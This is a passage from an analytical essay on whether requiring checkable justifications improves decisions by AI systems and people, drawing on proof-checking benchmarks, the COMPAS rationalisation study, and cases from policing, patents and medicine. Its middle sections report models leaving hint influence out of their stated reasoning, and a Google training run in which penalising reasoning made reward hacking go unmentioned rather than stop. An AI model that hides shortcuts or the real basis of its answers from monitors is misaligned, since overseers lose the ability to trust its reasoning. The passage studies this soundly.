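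*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows how easily a check can miss a translation error. If a translator reverses a "greater than" sign, a solver may still report that the conditions can be satisfied, as it would for the correct version. For example, a bank might require that an applicant's income exceed their repayments. A translation that requires repayments to exceed income can also be satisfied, because some applicants would meet it.

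Ambiguous wording causes similar trouble. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a translator may silently pick one of several readings, so that every later proof succeeds for the wrong specification. It proposes testing whether different translations are logically equivalent and, if differences persist, having a person clarify the original wording.

A designer can also require a certificate for the translation itself. The checker in *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation only if it is equivalent to a reading the system derived from the sentence by linguistic analysis. Otherwise it reports that it found no such reading, that the check was inconclusive, or that the translation is malformed. A correct translation of an unusual sentence could therefore fail because the analysis doesn't cover such sentences. Using a language model as the judge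 would cover more sentences, but *Position* (2026), a paper on certified reasoning, notes that soundness then becomes probabilistic.

Zhai and colleagues built Visored, a system that accepts proofs in a restricted form of mathematical English. To see how much mathematics it could handle, they had Claude write proofs for 244 problems from the standard collection miniF2F and revise each one until Visored accepted it or Claude gave up.

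| Type of problem | Proofs accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Algebra | 86 of 88 | 98% |
| Number theory | 66 of 68 | 97% |
| American competitions (AMC and AIME) | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 7 of 20 | 35% |

The olympiad problems are harder, but Zhai and colleagues trace almost all 22 failures to the checker, Visored, rather than to Claude. For example, Visored had no general rule for a well-known inequality between averages and lacked the rule that the tangent of an angle is its sine divided by its cosine. It could not handle any problems that need heavy combinatorial counting. The unanswered problems were largely those in parts of mathematics that Visored's builders had not covered.

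The overall rate of 91% may not hold for new problems, because Zhai and colleagues added rules to Visored whenever they found a gap and then calculated the rate on the same problems. Their additions also show that such gaps can close quickly when the missing rule is one every mathematician knows.

### Formal and informal proofs

Mathematics is a good place to measure how much strict checking leaves unanswered, because people can grade a proof written in ordinary prose and a computer can check a formal one. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 expert judges grade more than 5,000 proofs by language models. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83%, while Goedel-Prover-V2, which Dekoninck and colleagues describe as the best formal model, solved less than 19%.

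By these figures, requiring formal proof would have left more than three-quarters of the solvable problems without an accepted answer, though the true share was probably smaller. The two systems are different models, and the prose figure comes from a sample of 114 problems while the formal one covers the whole benchmark. Seed-Prover, a more elaborate system that can work on a problem in stages, had already reached 50% with formal proofs.

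The same research also shows why a strict checker is useful. On a set of problems with known final answers, only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a correct proof. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right final answers about equally often, but requiring a valid proof lowered o3's score by almost 30%, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a checker, nearly all of the failures would have looked like answers. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

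Checking proofs written in prose is less reliable than checking formal proofs, but not by much. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the judges about as often as they agreed with each other. But a model is a poor choice to check its own work, since three of the four models tested judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs.

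A checker can also increase the number of right answers if the model can try more than once. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems, then had the same model compare them in pairs to choose the best. The chosen proof was correct 47% of the time, compared with 26% for a single attempt.

### Which theorems models can prove

*Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on formal proof in working software projects. Each model made one attempt at each of 100 theorems written for Coq, a proof-checking system similar to Lean. Coq accepted only 21 of the 600 attempts.

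The best model, Gemma 4, proved 8 of the 34 theorems whose human proofs were at most three lines long, and 4 of the 43 with human proofs of four to ten lines. None of the models proved any of the 23 theorems with longer human proofs. If the two best models had done as well on these as on the medium ones, they would have proved about four between them, so the result suggests that the models do worse on theorems with longer proofs, but it could partly be luck. The models proved theorems across a wide range of subjects, with at least one in 10 of the 12 projects. The main exception was a library about regular languages, where they proved none of ten theorems.

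Many of the failures had little to do with logic. Qwen 3.5 hit the length limit on 98 of its 100 attempts, and DeepSeek Coder made syntax errors in 93. We can't tell from these attempts whether the model had a workable idea, but a formal checker rejects them anyway. The models were small and had no chance to correct their mistakes, so the results don't describe the best systems available in 2026.

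The best systems used to do better in some fields than others, too. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a geometry system, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs. The only problems it didn't solve were the two in combinatorics, where a short verbal argument can be long and awkward to write formally. A year later, as Zhai and colleagues recount, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard by writing its proofs in ordinary language. It still looked then as if formal proof might hold AI back on the hardest problems.

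### Formal proofs of harder theorems

Formalisation was still a serious obstacle for some projects in November 2025. Le Duc and Liberti (2025) reported AI-generated arguments for about a third of 66 open conjectures in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*. They warned readers not to treat any of these arguments as correct yet, partly because formalising them in Lean was taking much longer than expected.

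Systems built for formal proof have done much better. Zhai and colleagues report that the best of them now solve nearly all of miniF2F, and that Seed-Prover has also solved most of the recent olympiad problems. Requiring formal proof therefore no longer limits AI to short or routine theorems. But these systems start from a statement already in formal language, so someone still has to translate the question into that language.

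In Le Duc and Liberti's procedure for mathematical proofs, a person checks only that the formal premises and conclusion match the original theorem, and Lean checks everything in between. Even when the proof is long, the part that must be translated faithfully can be short enough for an expert to read closely. Most other fields lack this advantage; a bank, for example, has no comparable statement of what makes a lending decision right.

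### Training on what a checker accepts

Requiring a checkable proof could have a larger effect during training than on finished answers, because a model gets better at whatever earns reward. The theory that effort moves to measured tasks predicts that the model's skill would then shift toward checkable work, unless practice on checkable work also improves its other work.

Some evidence suggests that models neglect what their training doesn't reward. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, the solutions became harder for people to follow. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed similarly on final answers but very differently on proofs. This could also be because o3's training rewarded little besides the answer, although the comparison can't establish that.

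Other evidence suggests helpful side effects. In the prover–verifier game, training the helpful prover to convince a small model also made its solutions easier for people to check, although people played no part in the reward.

The choice of training examples could still cause a shift. Zhai and colleagues suggest using Visored's verdicts as a reward signal and to filter machine-written proofs for training data. Applied to the problems in their test, this filter would have kept proofs for 98% of the algebra problems but only 35% of the olympiad ones. A model trained on the result would get less practice on the problems that Visored handled badly, and might produce fewer acceptable proofs for them in the next round.

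Kirchner and colleagues trained and tested their models only on school mathematics, as did Kim and Lee, so neither study can show whether skill carries over to other kinds of task. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for every right answer and the other only for right answers that a checker accepts. The developer could then compare them on tasks that people can grade but the checker can't, such as judging whether a hotel suits a family.

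## Can a system meet the requirement without changing its decisions?

A system can meet the requirement without changing any of its decisions if it can always find a reason that the checker accepts. It can decide each case as it did before and attach the reason afterwards. This is easier when the checker is less strict. A loan officer who only checks whether a reason sounds sensible rejects far fewer arguments than a proof checker, which rejects many correct ones because nobody has written them out in full.

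### Weak and strict checkers

A weak checker accepts almost any justification, whether the decision is right or wrong. Suppose the bank's checker accepts any true statement about an applicant that a reasonable lender might cite. Nearly every file contains facts for and against approval, so the lending system can justify either decision. It decides all 1,000 applications, sends none to the fallback, and makes the same 115 errors as it did without the requirement.

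Neither the shift claim nor the concentration claim holds here, but the requirement screened out nothing. By contrast, the strict checker described earlier, which accepted wrong decisions one fifth as often as right ones, let through only about 15 errors but rejected about 236 right decisions, 204 of them in hard cases.

The same checker can be weak in one case and strict in another. If all the acceptable reasons in a file support the same decision, the system has to make that decision or leave the case to the fallback. A requirement therefore constrains a system less when more cases have acceptable reasons on both sides.

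### A decision-maker with something to hide

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, imagined an organisation that wants to defend every decision it makes, and counted how often it could find a reason that would survive a check. Their court data covered 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial system called COMPAS had rated as likely or unlikely to reoffend. The data also recorded who reoffended within two years. Zhou and Joachims used 4,937 of the records as a public source for checking reasons, and the other 1,235 as new cases to decide.

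A reason could cite one or two facts about the person's current charge or past convictions, but could not mention race, sex or age. It could support a "high-risk" decision only if people in the public records who shared the cited facts reoffended significantly more often than arrested people in general, and a "low-risk" decision only if they reoffended significantly less often.

Zhou and Joachims compared four ways of making the decisions:

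| How the system decided | Decisions with an acceptable reason |
|---|---|
| COMPAS's own ratings | 91.5% |
| By race alone | 88.2% |
| With perfect foresight | 91.7% |
| At random | 83.2% |

A system that discriminated deliberately could give a true, relevant and statistically supported reason to almost as many people as a system that was never wrong. In 68.5% of cases, the records supported acceptable reasons for both decisions, so the check could not constrain any system's choice in those cases. Letting reasons cite a third fact changed these figures by less than half a percentage point.

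The check still had some value. In the other 389 cases, acceptable reasons supported only one decision, and in 286 of those cases it was the right one. So 92% of right decisions and 77% of wrong ones had an acceptable reason. The table shows what would happen if the bank's checker accepted the lending system's decisions at those rates.

| Checker | Applications the system decides | Errors among them | Right decisions rejected |
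|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 115 (11.5%) | 0 |
| Accepts at the rates in the court data | 900 | 88 (9.8%) | 74 |
| Strict checker from the earlier example | 665 | 15 (2.3%) | 236 |

In the middle row, the bank blocks 27 errors but also 74 right decisions. That reduces total errors only if the fallback is wrong in less than about 26.5% of the cases it receives.

These results come from a simulation. No defendant or auditor saw the reasons, and Zhou and Joachims assumed that any reason that met their rules would satisfy its recipient. A more careful checker could also demand stronger statistical evidence, to allow for the number of comparisons the organisation could choose from. Zhou and Joachims did not correct for this, because someone who receives a single reason cannot know how many others the organisation considered. With a stricter standard, the checker would probably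 reject more correct decisions too.

### Looking at many justifications together

A person who receives one letter can't compare it with others, so Zhou and Joachims also considered an auditor who could see every case, decision and reason. For each reason, the auditor finds everyone in the test cases it would apply to and calculates the share who got the same decision. A low share means the organisation relied on a reason in one case and ignored it in others.

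The average share was 67% for COMPAS's own ratings, 61% for the system that decided by race, and 49% for random decisions. Even the system with perfect foresight averaged only 66%. One or two facts about a person's record don't determine whether they will reoffend, so short reasons have many exceptions even when every decision is right.

The pooled reasons therefore contained many contradictions but didn't show what caused them. The racist system and the perfect one differed by about five percentage points, and a real auditor would usually have only one system's results. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold below which an auditor could conclude that a system was hiding something.

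Zhou and Joachims got better results when they let the auditor write reasons that could mention race, with up to three facts in each. For the system that decided by race, the share of people with the same decision rose from 62% to 92%, while for COMPAS it rose only from 67% to 69%. The auditor needs the facts and the decision in each case to make this comparison, but not the organisation's own reasons. They conclude that giving outsiders access to decisions may do more to expose an unfair system than a right to an explanation.

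However, the auditor has to guess which factor to test. Race is an obvious candidate, but an auditor may never think to look for the lending system's pattern across two hundred small features, because they have no name for it.

### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Zhou and Joachims built a system to rationalise, but language models can also leave out the real basis of an answer without being designed to. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

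In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that hints could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. Anthropic researchers ran a larger test in 2025. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young gave 12 open models, including DeepSeek-R1, 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did. These rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. This difference is too small to explain the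 whole range between models.

Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the models' private thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. Final answers may also simply be short and leave out most of the private thinking. In either case, a checker who reads only the final answer would miss most of these influences, as would the bank's loan officer if the lending system submits a finished letter.

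Written reasoning is more trustworthy on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that it can also be "performative", with the model continuing to write long after it has settled on an answer.

Justifications may be least informative when the reasons for a decision are hard to put into words, which is also when the requirement is hardest to meet honestly. When a model has to do a long calculation, it may need to write down the steps, so the text is likely to reflect what it did. If it instead recognises a pattern it can't name, it can answer without writing anything, and any reason it then gives is more likely to be a rationalisation. This is an inference, since the hint experiments didn't sort questions by how easily someone could state the reasons for an answer.

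A developer can test for rationalisation by changing the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes with it, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes. If the lending system refuses an applicant however the developer edits its written analysis, the refusal isn't based on that analysis, even if the two always agree in normal use. A loan officer who has only the finished letter can't run this test.

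### When training penalises the reasoning

An accident at Google shows how training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

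*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report about a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run.

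If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. This estimate is rough because Google measured typical features, not the number of shortcuts. Still, someone who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

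Google's result concerns a penalty on reasoning, not a justification requirement, because the model could act without offering acceptable grounds and no fallback took over when it didn't offer them. The result is relevant to a justification requirement mainly if a developer also trains the system on the checker's verdicts. If admitting the real basis of a decision makes rejection more likely, training will discourage the admission. It will discourage a bad decision only if the checker can detect that decision without the admission.

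Exposing a model's reasoning to rewards or penalties doesn't always have a visible effect. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its automated graders had accidentally been given the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become worse at revealing misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI still expects enough pressure on the reasoning to make it less revealing. The pressure may have been weaker than at Google, although the two companies also measured different things.

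Keeping rewards and penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it honest. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that training on results alone can favour motivated reasoning.

Newer models may also depend less on written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that stronger base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

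Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The reward doesn't depend on a checker's opinion, so the model isn't rewarded for hiding what a checker would dislike. The method made reasoning more informative in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because of training against a monitor. But it only ties the reasoning more closely to the output, so the lending system could disclose more of its reliance on its nameless pattern and still have no reason that the bank accepts.

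### Contradicting a false reason later

Defenders of justification requirements can reply, as Babic and colleagues do about people, that even an invented reason gives others something to contradict later. This reply may be stronger for software, because an investigator can rerun the same system on an altered case, whereas a human loan officer would remember the first decision.

*Position*, another 2026 paper, on making language models self-consistent, describes a test of this kind. The researcher takes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning, changes it in the input, and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose the lending system refuses someone a loan, citing their short time at their current address. An investigator could change the file to show ten years at that address and run the system again. If it still refused, the bank would have to explain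 why.

One failed test suggests that the stated reason is false but doesn't prove it, because an applicant may have two flaws that would each justify refusal. It is still better evidence than a contradiction between two people's cases, since such contradictions were common in the court data even when every decision was right.

But the applicant usually can't run the test, because it requires access to the system as it was on the day of the decision. The test also comes too late to prevent the refusal. False reasons can also mislead people trying to fix the system. A bank that studied its refusal letters might change how it weighs time at an address while the nameless pattern kept causing errors.

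## How have officials and doctors responded to having to give reasons?

People can also give reasons that had nothing to do with their decisions, so a duty to give reasons might change only what they write. One way to find out is to count their decisions. In the five cases below, such a duty, or how hard it was to meet, changed over time, and researchers or officials recorded what people decided. Unlike the experiments on models, these cases involve real workloads, supervisors and consequences.

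An officer may fear discipline, and a doctor may want to save time. A model has neither motive, but training that penalises rejected decisions or long searches could put similar pressure on it.

In all five cases, one option needed reasons and the alternative needed few or none.

| Case | What needed reasons | What needed few or none | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York police, 2013 | Stopping someone | Letting them walk on | Fewer stops, and a larger share found a weapon |
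| US patents, 2001–2012 | Rejecting an application | Granting a patent | More grants when examiners had less time |
| US immigration appeals, 2002 | Overturning a decision | Upholding it | More appeals rejected |
| Antibiotics for respiratory infections | Prescribing against the guidelines | Not prescribing | No clear effect in a small trial, fewer prescriptions in a larger one |
| US car safety, 1960s to 1980s | Setting a new safety standard | Recalling defective cars | By one account, fewer new standards and more recalls |

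### Police stops in New York

American police may briefly detain someone if they can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. New York officers made nearly 700,000 such stops in 2011 and recorded each one on a form made up mostly of tick boxes. They were also supposed to write the details in a notebook, but didn't have to show these notes to a supervisor after each shift.

On 5 March 2013 the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their notes on why they had stopped each person and hand them in at the end of every shift. Officers still didn't have to explain a decision not to stop someone. The order probably surprised them, because only the day before, lawyers suing the city had asked the court to require written reasons for stops.

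Mummolo, in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, studied about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which the officer suspected the person of carrying an illegal weapon. Whether the officer found one is a fairly objective test of that suspicion. For years before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops. On the day of the order, the rate jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how Mummolo modelled the trends before and after.

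The share of weapon stops that found a weapon rose because officers made fewer stops. Mummolo estimates that the number of weapon stops immediately fell by 31 to 121 a day, although the smallest estimates could be due to chance. The number of stops that found a weapon showed no clear change, with estimates between one fewer and two more a day. If that number stayed the same, a rise in the share from 3.5% to 4.5% would mean 22% fewer stops, and a rise to 8.5% would mean 59% fewer.

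So the stops that officers gave up seem to have been mostly ones that would have found nothing, which counts against the concentration claim. The hard-to-articulate case in policing is the experienced officer's hunch. If hunches that officers couldn't defend on paper had often been right, officers should have found fewer weapons when they stopped acting on them. A small loss could still have gone unnoticed, since one weapon a day is within the margin of error.

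Stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, but the share that found a weapon hardly changed, so making fewer stops was not enough by itself to improve the rate. Something about the order made officers more selective, and Mummolo's interviews with six officers suggest it was the prospect of scrutiny. One said supervisors were now "trying to find a reason to penalize us". Officers were already supposed to write the notes, so the main change was that they now had to submit them for checking.

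The evidence is much weaker for later years. The number of weapons found eventually fell to a low level, and Mummolo can't rule out a delayed effect of the order. But the city also lost the lawsuit, and a new mayor and police commissioner took over, so the fall may have had other causes. Homicides did not rise noticeably after the order. Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the gaps between racial groups in how often police found a weapon during a stop. He found some weak evidence that this rate improved more in neighbourhoods with more white residents.

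### Stops that nobody recorded

The main objection is that officers may have changed their records instead of their behaviour. An officer who found no weapon could have reported the stop under a different suspected crime, or not reported it at all. Either would raise the share of recorded weapon stops that found a weapon.

Mummolo tested whether officers had moved failed weapon stops into other categories. If they had, those categories should have grown, but recorded stops fell for every type of suspected crime. The share of other stops that turned up a weapon should also have fallen, but it didn't. The people and circumstances in those other stops also didn't become more like those in weapon stops.

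Unreported stops are harder to test for because they leave no record. Mummolo argues that hiding a stop was riskier for officers than reporting one that found nothing, especially if they were in uniform, because the person stopped could identify them in a complaint. The improvement was nearly the same when he looked only at uniformed officers, who made about 70% of the stops.

Later evidence shows that many stops do go unreported. The court that heard the lawsuit appointed a monitor, who gave the court the results of a study of body-camera recordings from spring 2022 (Denerstein, 2025, *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk*). Retired judges watched the recordings and compared them with the paperwork. In encounters that officers had labelled as stops, or that matched a stop report, 23% of the people stopped had no report. The judges also found unreported stops in 3% of the encounters that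 officers had labelled as low-level. Officers recorded about 200,000 low-level encounters in the two months studied, so roughly 6,000 of them may have included an unreported stop.

Unreported stops could explain some of Mummolo's result. If officers had begun hiding 23% of their weapon stops on the day of the order, and had hidden only those that found nothing, the recorded rate would have risen from 3.5% to about 4.5%. That matches his lowest estimate but is well below his highest, and there is no evidence that hiding began so suddenly or was so selective. In 2022, the judges found that 72% of reported stops and 71% of unreported ones were lawful, so officers don't seem to have mainly hidden the stops they couldn't defend. This is only indirect evidence about 2013, when officers had no body cameras and faced different rules.

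The monitor's study also raises doubts about the supervisors who checked the stops. Supervisors found that 11 of 1,178 reported stops lacked the required suspicion, while the judges found 117. If supervisors were equally lenient in 2013, officers became more selective even though the people reading their notes would have accepted almost anything they wrote. The threat of a check can apparently change decisions for a while even if the check is weak. An AI system trained on the supervisors' verdicts would learn how weak the check was, and officers may learn this too.

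Stops were much more often unlawful when officers had to supply the grounds themselves. The judges found that 46% of stops based on officers' own observations were unconstitutional, compared with 11% of stops that began with a call to the police or a witness at the scene. A caller's description gives an officer something specific to cite. The judges assessed whether officers had adequate grounds, so these figures don't measure how often the officers' suspicions were right.

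### Patents that are easier to grant than to refuse

An American patent examiner has to grant a patent unless they can give written reasons for rejecting the application. A grant needs almost no written argument, so approving takes less explaining than refusing, as it does under the American credit rules.

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied what happens when examiners have less time to find reasons. The rule on giving reasons stayed the same, but the Patent Office expects examiners to work faster each time they move up a pay grade. Between the lowest and highest grades in the study, the time per application roughly halves, from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for artificial intelligence and from 19.7 to 10.2 for compound tools, one of the simplest fields.

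The study covers more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2001 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so the results can't simply reflect the promotion of more lenient people. Examiners' grant rates rose by 18.6 percentage points from the lowest grade to the highest, or by 10.3 points after allowing for their years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

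The grounds for rejection changed too. To reject an invention as not new, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, the examiner usually has to piece together several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, which takes longer. Obviousness made up about 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share fell by 5 points between the lowest and highest grades. The other grounds did not become less common.

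This is close to what the shift claim predicts. When reasons took more effort to produce, examiners gave up more of the rejections that were hardest to justify. But an examiner with more time could have written those reasons, whereas more time would not produce a name for the pattern the lending system used.

The additional patents also seem to have been weaker. Many American applicants also apply in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Among inventions submitted to all three offices, those approved by the highest-grade American examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices than those approved by the lowest-grade examiners. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that this is a rough measure of quality. They estimate that if every examiner had as much time as the lowest grade gets, the American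 office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

Lighter supervision is the main rival explanation. Examiners in the top grades can sign off their own decisions, so they may do less work because nobody checks it. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that brought no formal change in supervision. Grant rates then fell as examiners spent longer in the same grade, which fits examiners learning to work within a new time limit better than it fits growing neglect. Supervisors may still have informally eased their checks after promotions at the lower grades.

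The time explanation seems better supported, but both explanations depend on examiners having to argue for a rejection and not for a grant. An examiner who does less work, for whatever reason, therefore grants more patents. If grants needed equally detailed reasons, less time might lead to longer delays, or to more wrong grants and more wrong rejections.

### Immigration appeals without an opinion

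The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Department of Justice, reviews immigration judges' decisions, including many deportation orders. In 2002 the department greatly expanded a procedure called affirmance without opinion, in which one Board member could uphold a judge's decision with a short standard order. Overturning a decision still required a written opinion and often a three-member panel.

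The share of appeals that the Board rejected rose from 59% to 86% in a year.

The government argued that people still received reasons, and that the Board had only stopped writing a second explanation where the immigration judge's was good enough. The judge's decision became the government's final decision and could still be challenged in a federal court. Board members were supposed to use the short order only if they agreed with the result.

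That is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but it doesn't explain the figures. If Board members had simply stopped writing opinions, they should have rejected about as many appeals as before. But the department changed several other things at about the same time, which makes the figures hard to interpret. Single members took over much of the work of three-person panels, and the Board had to clear a large backlog quickly. The department also limited the Board's power to re-examine facts and planned to cut its size from 23 positions to 11.

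Any of these changes could have raised the rejection rate. Members who feared for their jobs may have been reluctant to overturn decisions, and one person may miss an error that a panel would have caught. The Board may also have dealt with the weakest appeals first. The result points in the same direction as the patent study but is much weaker evidence, because nobody can tell how much of the rise came from dropping the opinions.

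### Written reasons for antibiotics

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't work against. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) tested a prompt that appeared when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. It summarised the guideline and asked for a written reason, which other clinicians could see in the patient's record. If the doctor left it blank, the record would show that no justification was given. A doctor who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.

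This is weaker than the justification requirement defined earlier, because the prescription went through no matter what the doctor wrote. The prompt also did not appear in some cases where the guideline was a poor fit, such as when patients had certain chronic conditions like heart failure or serious lung disease.

The pilot trial involved 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic and tested the prompt alongside two other measures, a list of alternative treatments and a monthly comparison with colleagues. The same group then ran a larger trial, which Meeker, Linder and colleagues reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016). The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for diagnoses where they aren't needed.

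| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, clinicians with the prompt | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| Pilot, clinicians without the prompt | 29.4% | 5.9% |
| Larger trial, practices with the prompt | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Larger trial, practices with none of the measures | 24.1% | 13.1% |

In the pilot, prescribing fell steeply whether or not a prompt required clinicians to give a reason, and the prompt had no detectable additional effect. All the participants had completed a training module and knew that researchers were watching their prescriptions. The prescribing rate of ten doctors at the same clinic who did not take part fell much less, from 35.3% to 28.6%. The pilot was also too small to rule out a useful effect from the prompt.

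In the larger trial, however, prescribing fell by about 7 points more in practices with the prompt than in those with none of the measures. Together, the two trials suggest that having to write a reason can improve decisions, but being watched may account for much of the improvement.

A requirement like this could also stop doctors from prescribing antibiotics to people who need them. In the pilot, Persell and colleagues looked for patients who had gone without an antibiotic and then returned with a bacterial infection. They found eight who might have benefited from an earlier prescription, spread evenly across the groups. None died or had a prolonged hospital stay. This is mildly reassuring, but eight cases are too few to show whether the prompt caused harm.

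There is little other research on such prompts. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reviewed 17 studies of ways to influence doctors' decisions and classed only two as tests of written justification. Another study in the review asked doctors to decide whether to prescribe statins to eligible patients and to justify the choice. Prescriptions rose by an estimated 4.1 points, but the increase could have been due to chance.

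### Changing the diagnosis instead of the treatment

A doctor can avoid having to defend an antibiotic prescription by recording a diagnosis that sometimes calls for antibiotics, such as sinusitis, instead of a common cold, which never does. According to *Implementing with intention*, doctors who prescribe a lot of antibiotics are already more likely to choose diagnoses that allow them.

Persell and colleagues checked whether doctors in their pilot were relabelling colds as sinusitis, and found no sign of it. Relabelling should have made diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics less common, but they rose slightly, from 26.0% of respiratory visits to 28.7%.

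Oertli, Staub and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking*, studied a lighter requirement at 12 walk-in clinics in Tennessee. From May 2022, clinicians had to choose a reason from a list whenever they ordered an antibiotic. The researchers compared the chosen reasons with the diagnoses in the clinicians' notes. The reasons matched 95.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the billing codes used before the change.

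Bronchitis was one of two exceptions. Its billing codes had matched the notes 92.3% of the time and the new labels matched 88.9%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .71). Oertli and colleagues suggest that the drop may be because the bronchitis option carried a warning that antibiotics are typically not indicated. A clinician might have written "bronchitis" in the notes and then picked a label without a warning. This is plausible, but a difference this small is not good evidence that the requirement made clinicians mislabel bronchitis.

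Prescribing seems to have improved. The share of antibiotics that fitted both local and national guidelines rose from 63% to 68%, and the share that fitted neither fell from 21% to 15%. The reviewers knew which prescriptions were written after the change, which may have influenced their judgements. They also looked only at visits that ended with an antibiotic, so the study can't show whether clinicians prescribed fewer antibiotics.

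Clearer evidence of relabelling comes from seven walk-in clinics in Iowa. Percival, Dukes and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing*, studied what happened when managers began showing clinicians how often they prescribed antibiotics for conditions that never need them. The measure left out any visit with at least one diagnosis that might justify an antibiotic, so a clinician could remove a visit from the score by recording a different diagnosis or adding another.

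Use of the monitored diagnoses fell by 24% when the feedback began, but antibiotic prescriptions across all visits fell by only 8% and then began to rise slowly. One clinician told the researchers, "I've only changed how I play the computer game." Some of the change may have been honest correction, since several clinicians said the feedback had shown them they were using the wrong codes. Percival and colleagues had no control group, and the pandemic overlapped with the start of the programme.

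The Iowa clinicians had to meet a target and did not have to write reasons, so their behaviour shows only that people will relabel cases when the label affects how they are judged. In Iowa, a new diagnosis improved a clinician's score and had no downside for them. To avoid the prompt in the Chicago pilot, a clinician would have had to enter a diagnosis that was not on the list that triggered it, and writing a sentence of free text may have been less trouble than entering a false diagnosis.

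### Car safety standards and recalls

In the cases so far, people chose between two answers to the same question, but an organisation can also switch to a different kind of work that is easier to defend. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the American car safety regulator did this.

Congress created the auto safety regulator in the 1960s to set standards that would push manufacturers to build safer cars. Manufacturers could challenge a standard in court, and judges expected the agency to show that the standard was practicable and its tests were sound. This was hard to show for technology that few cars had used yet. In 1972, for example, a court sent back a rule that would have led to airbags because it found that the specifications for the crash-test dummy weren't objective enough.

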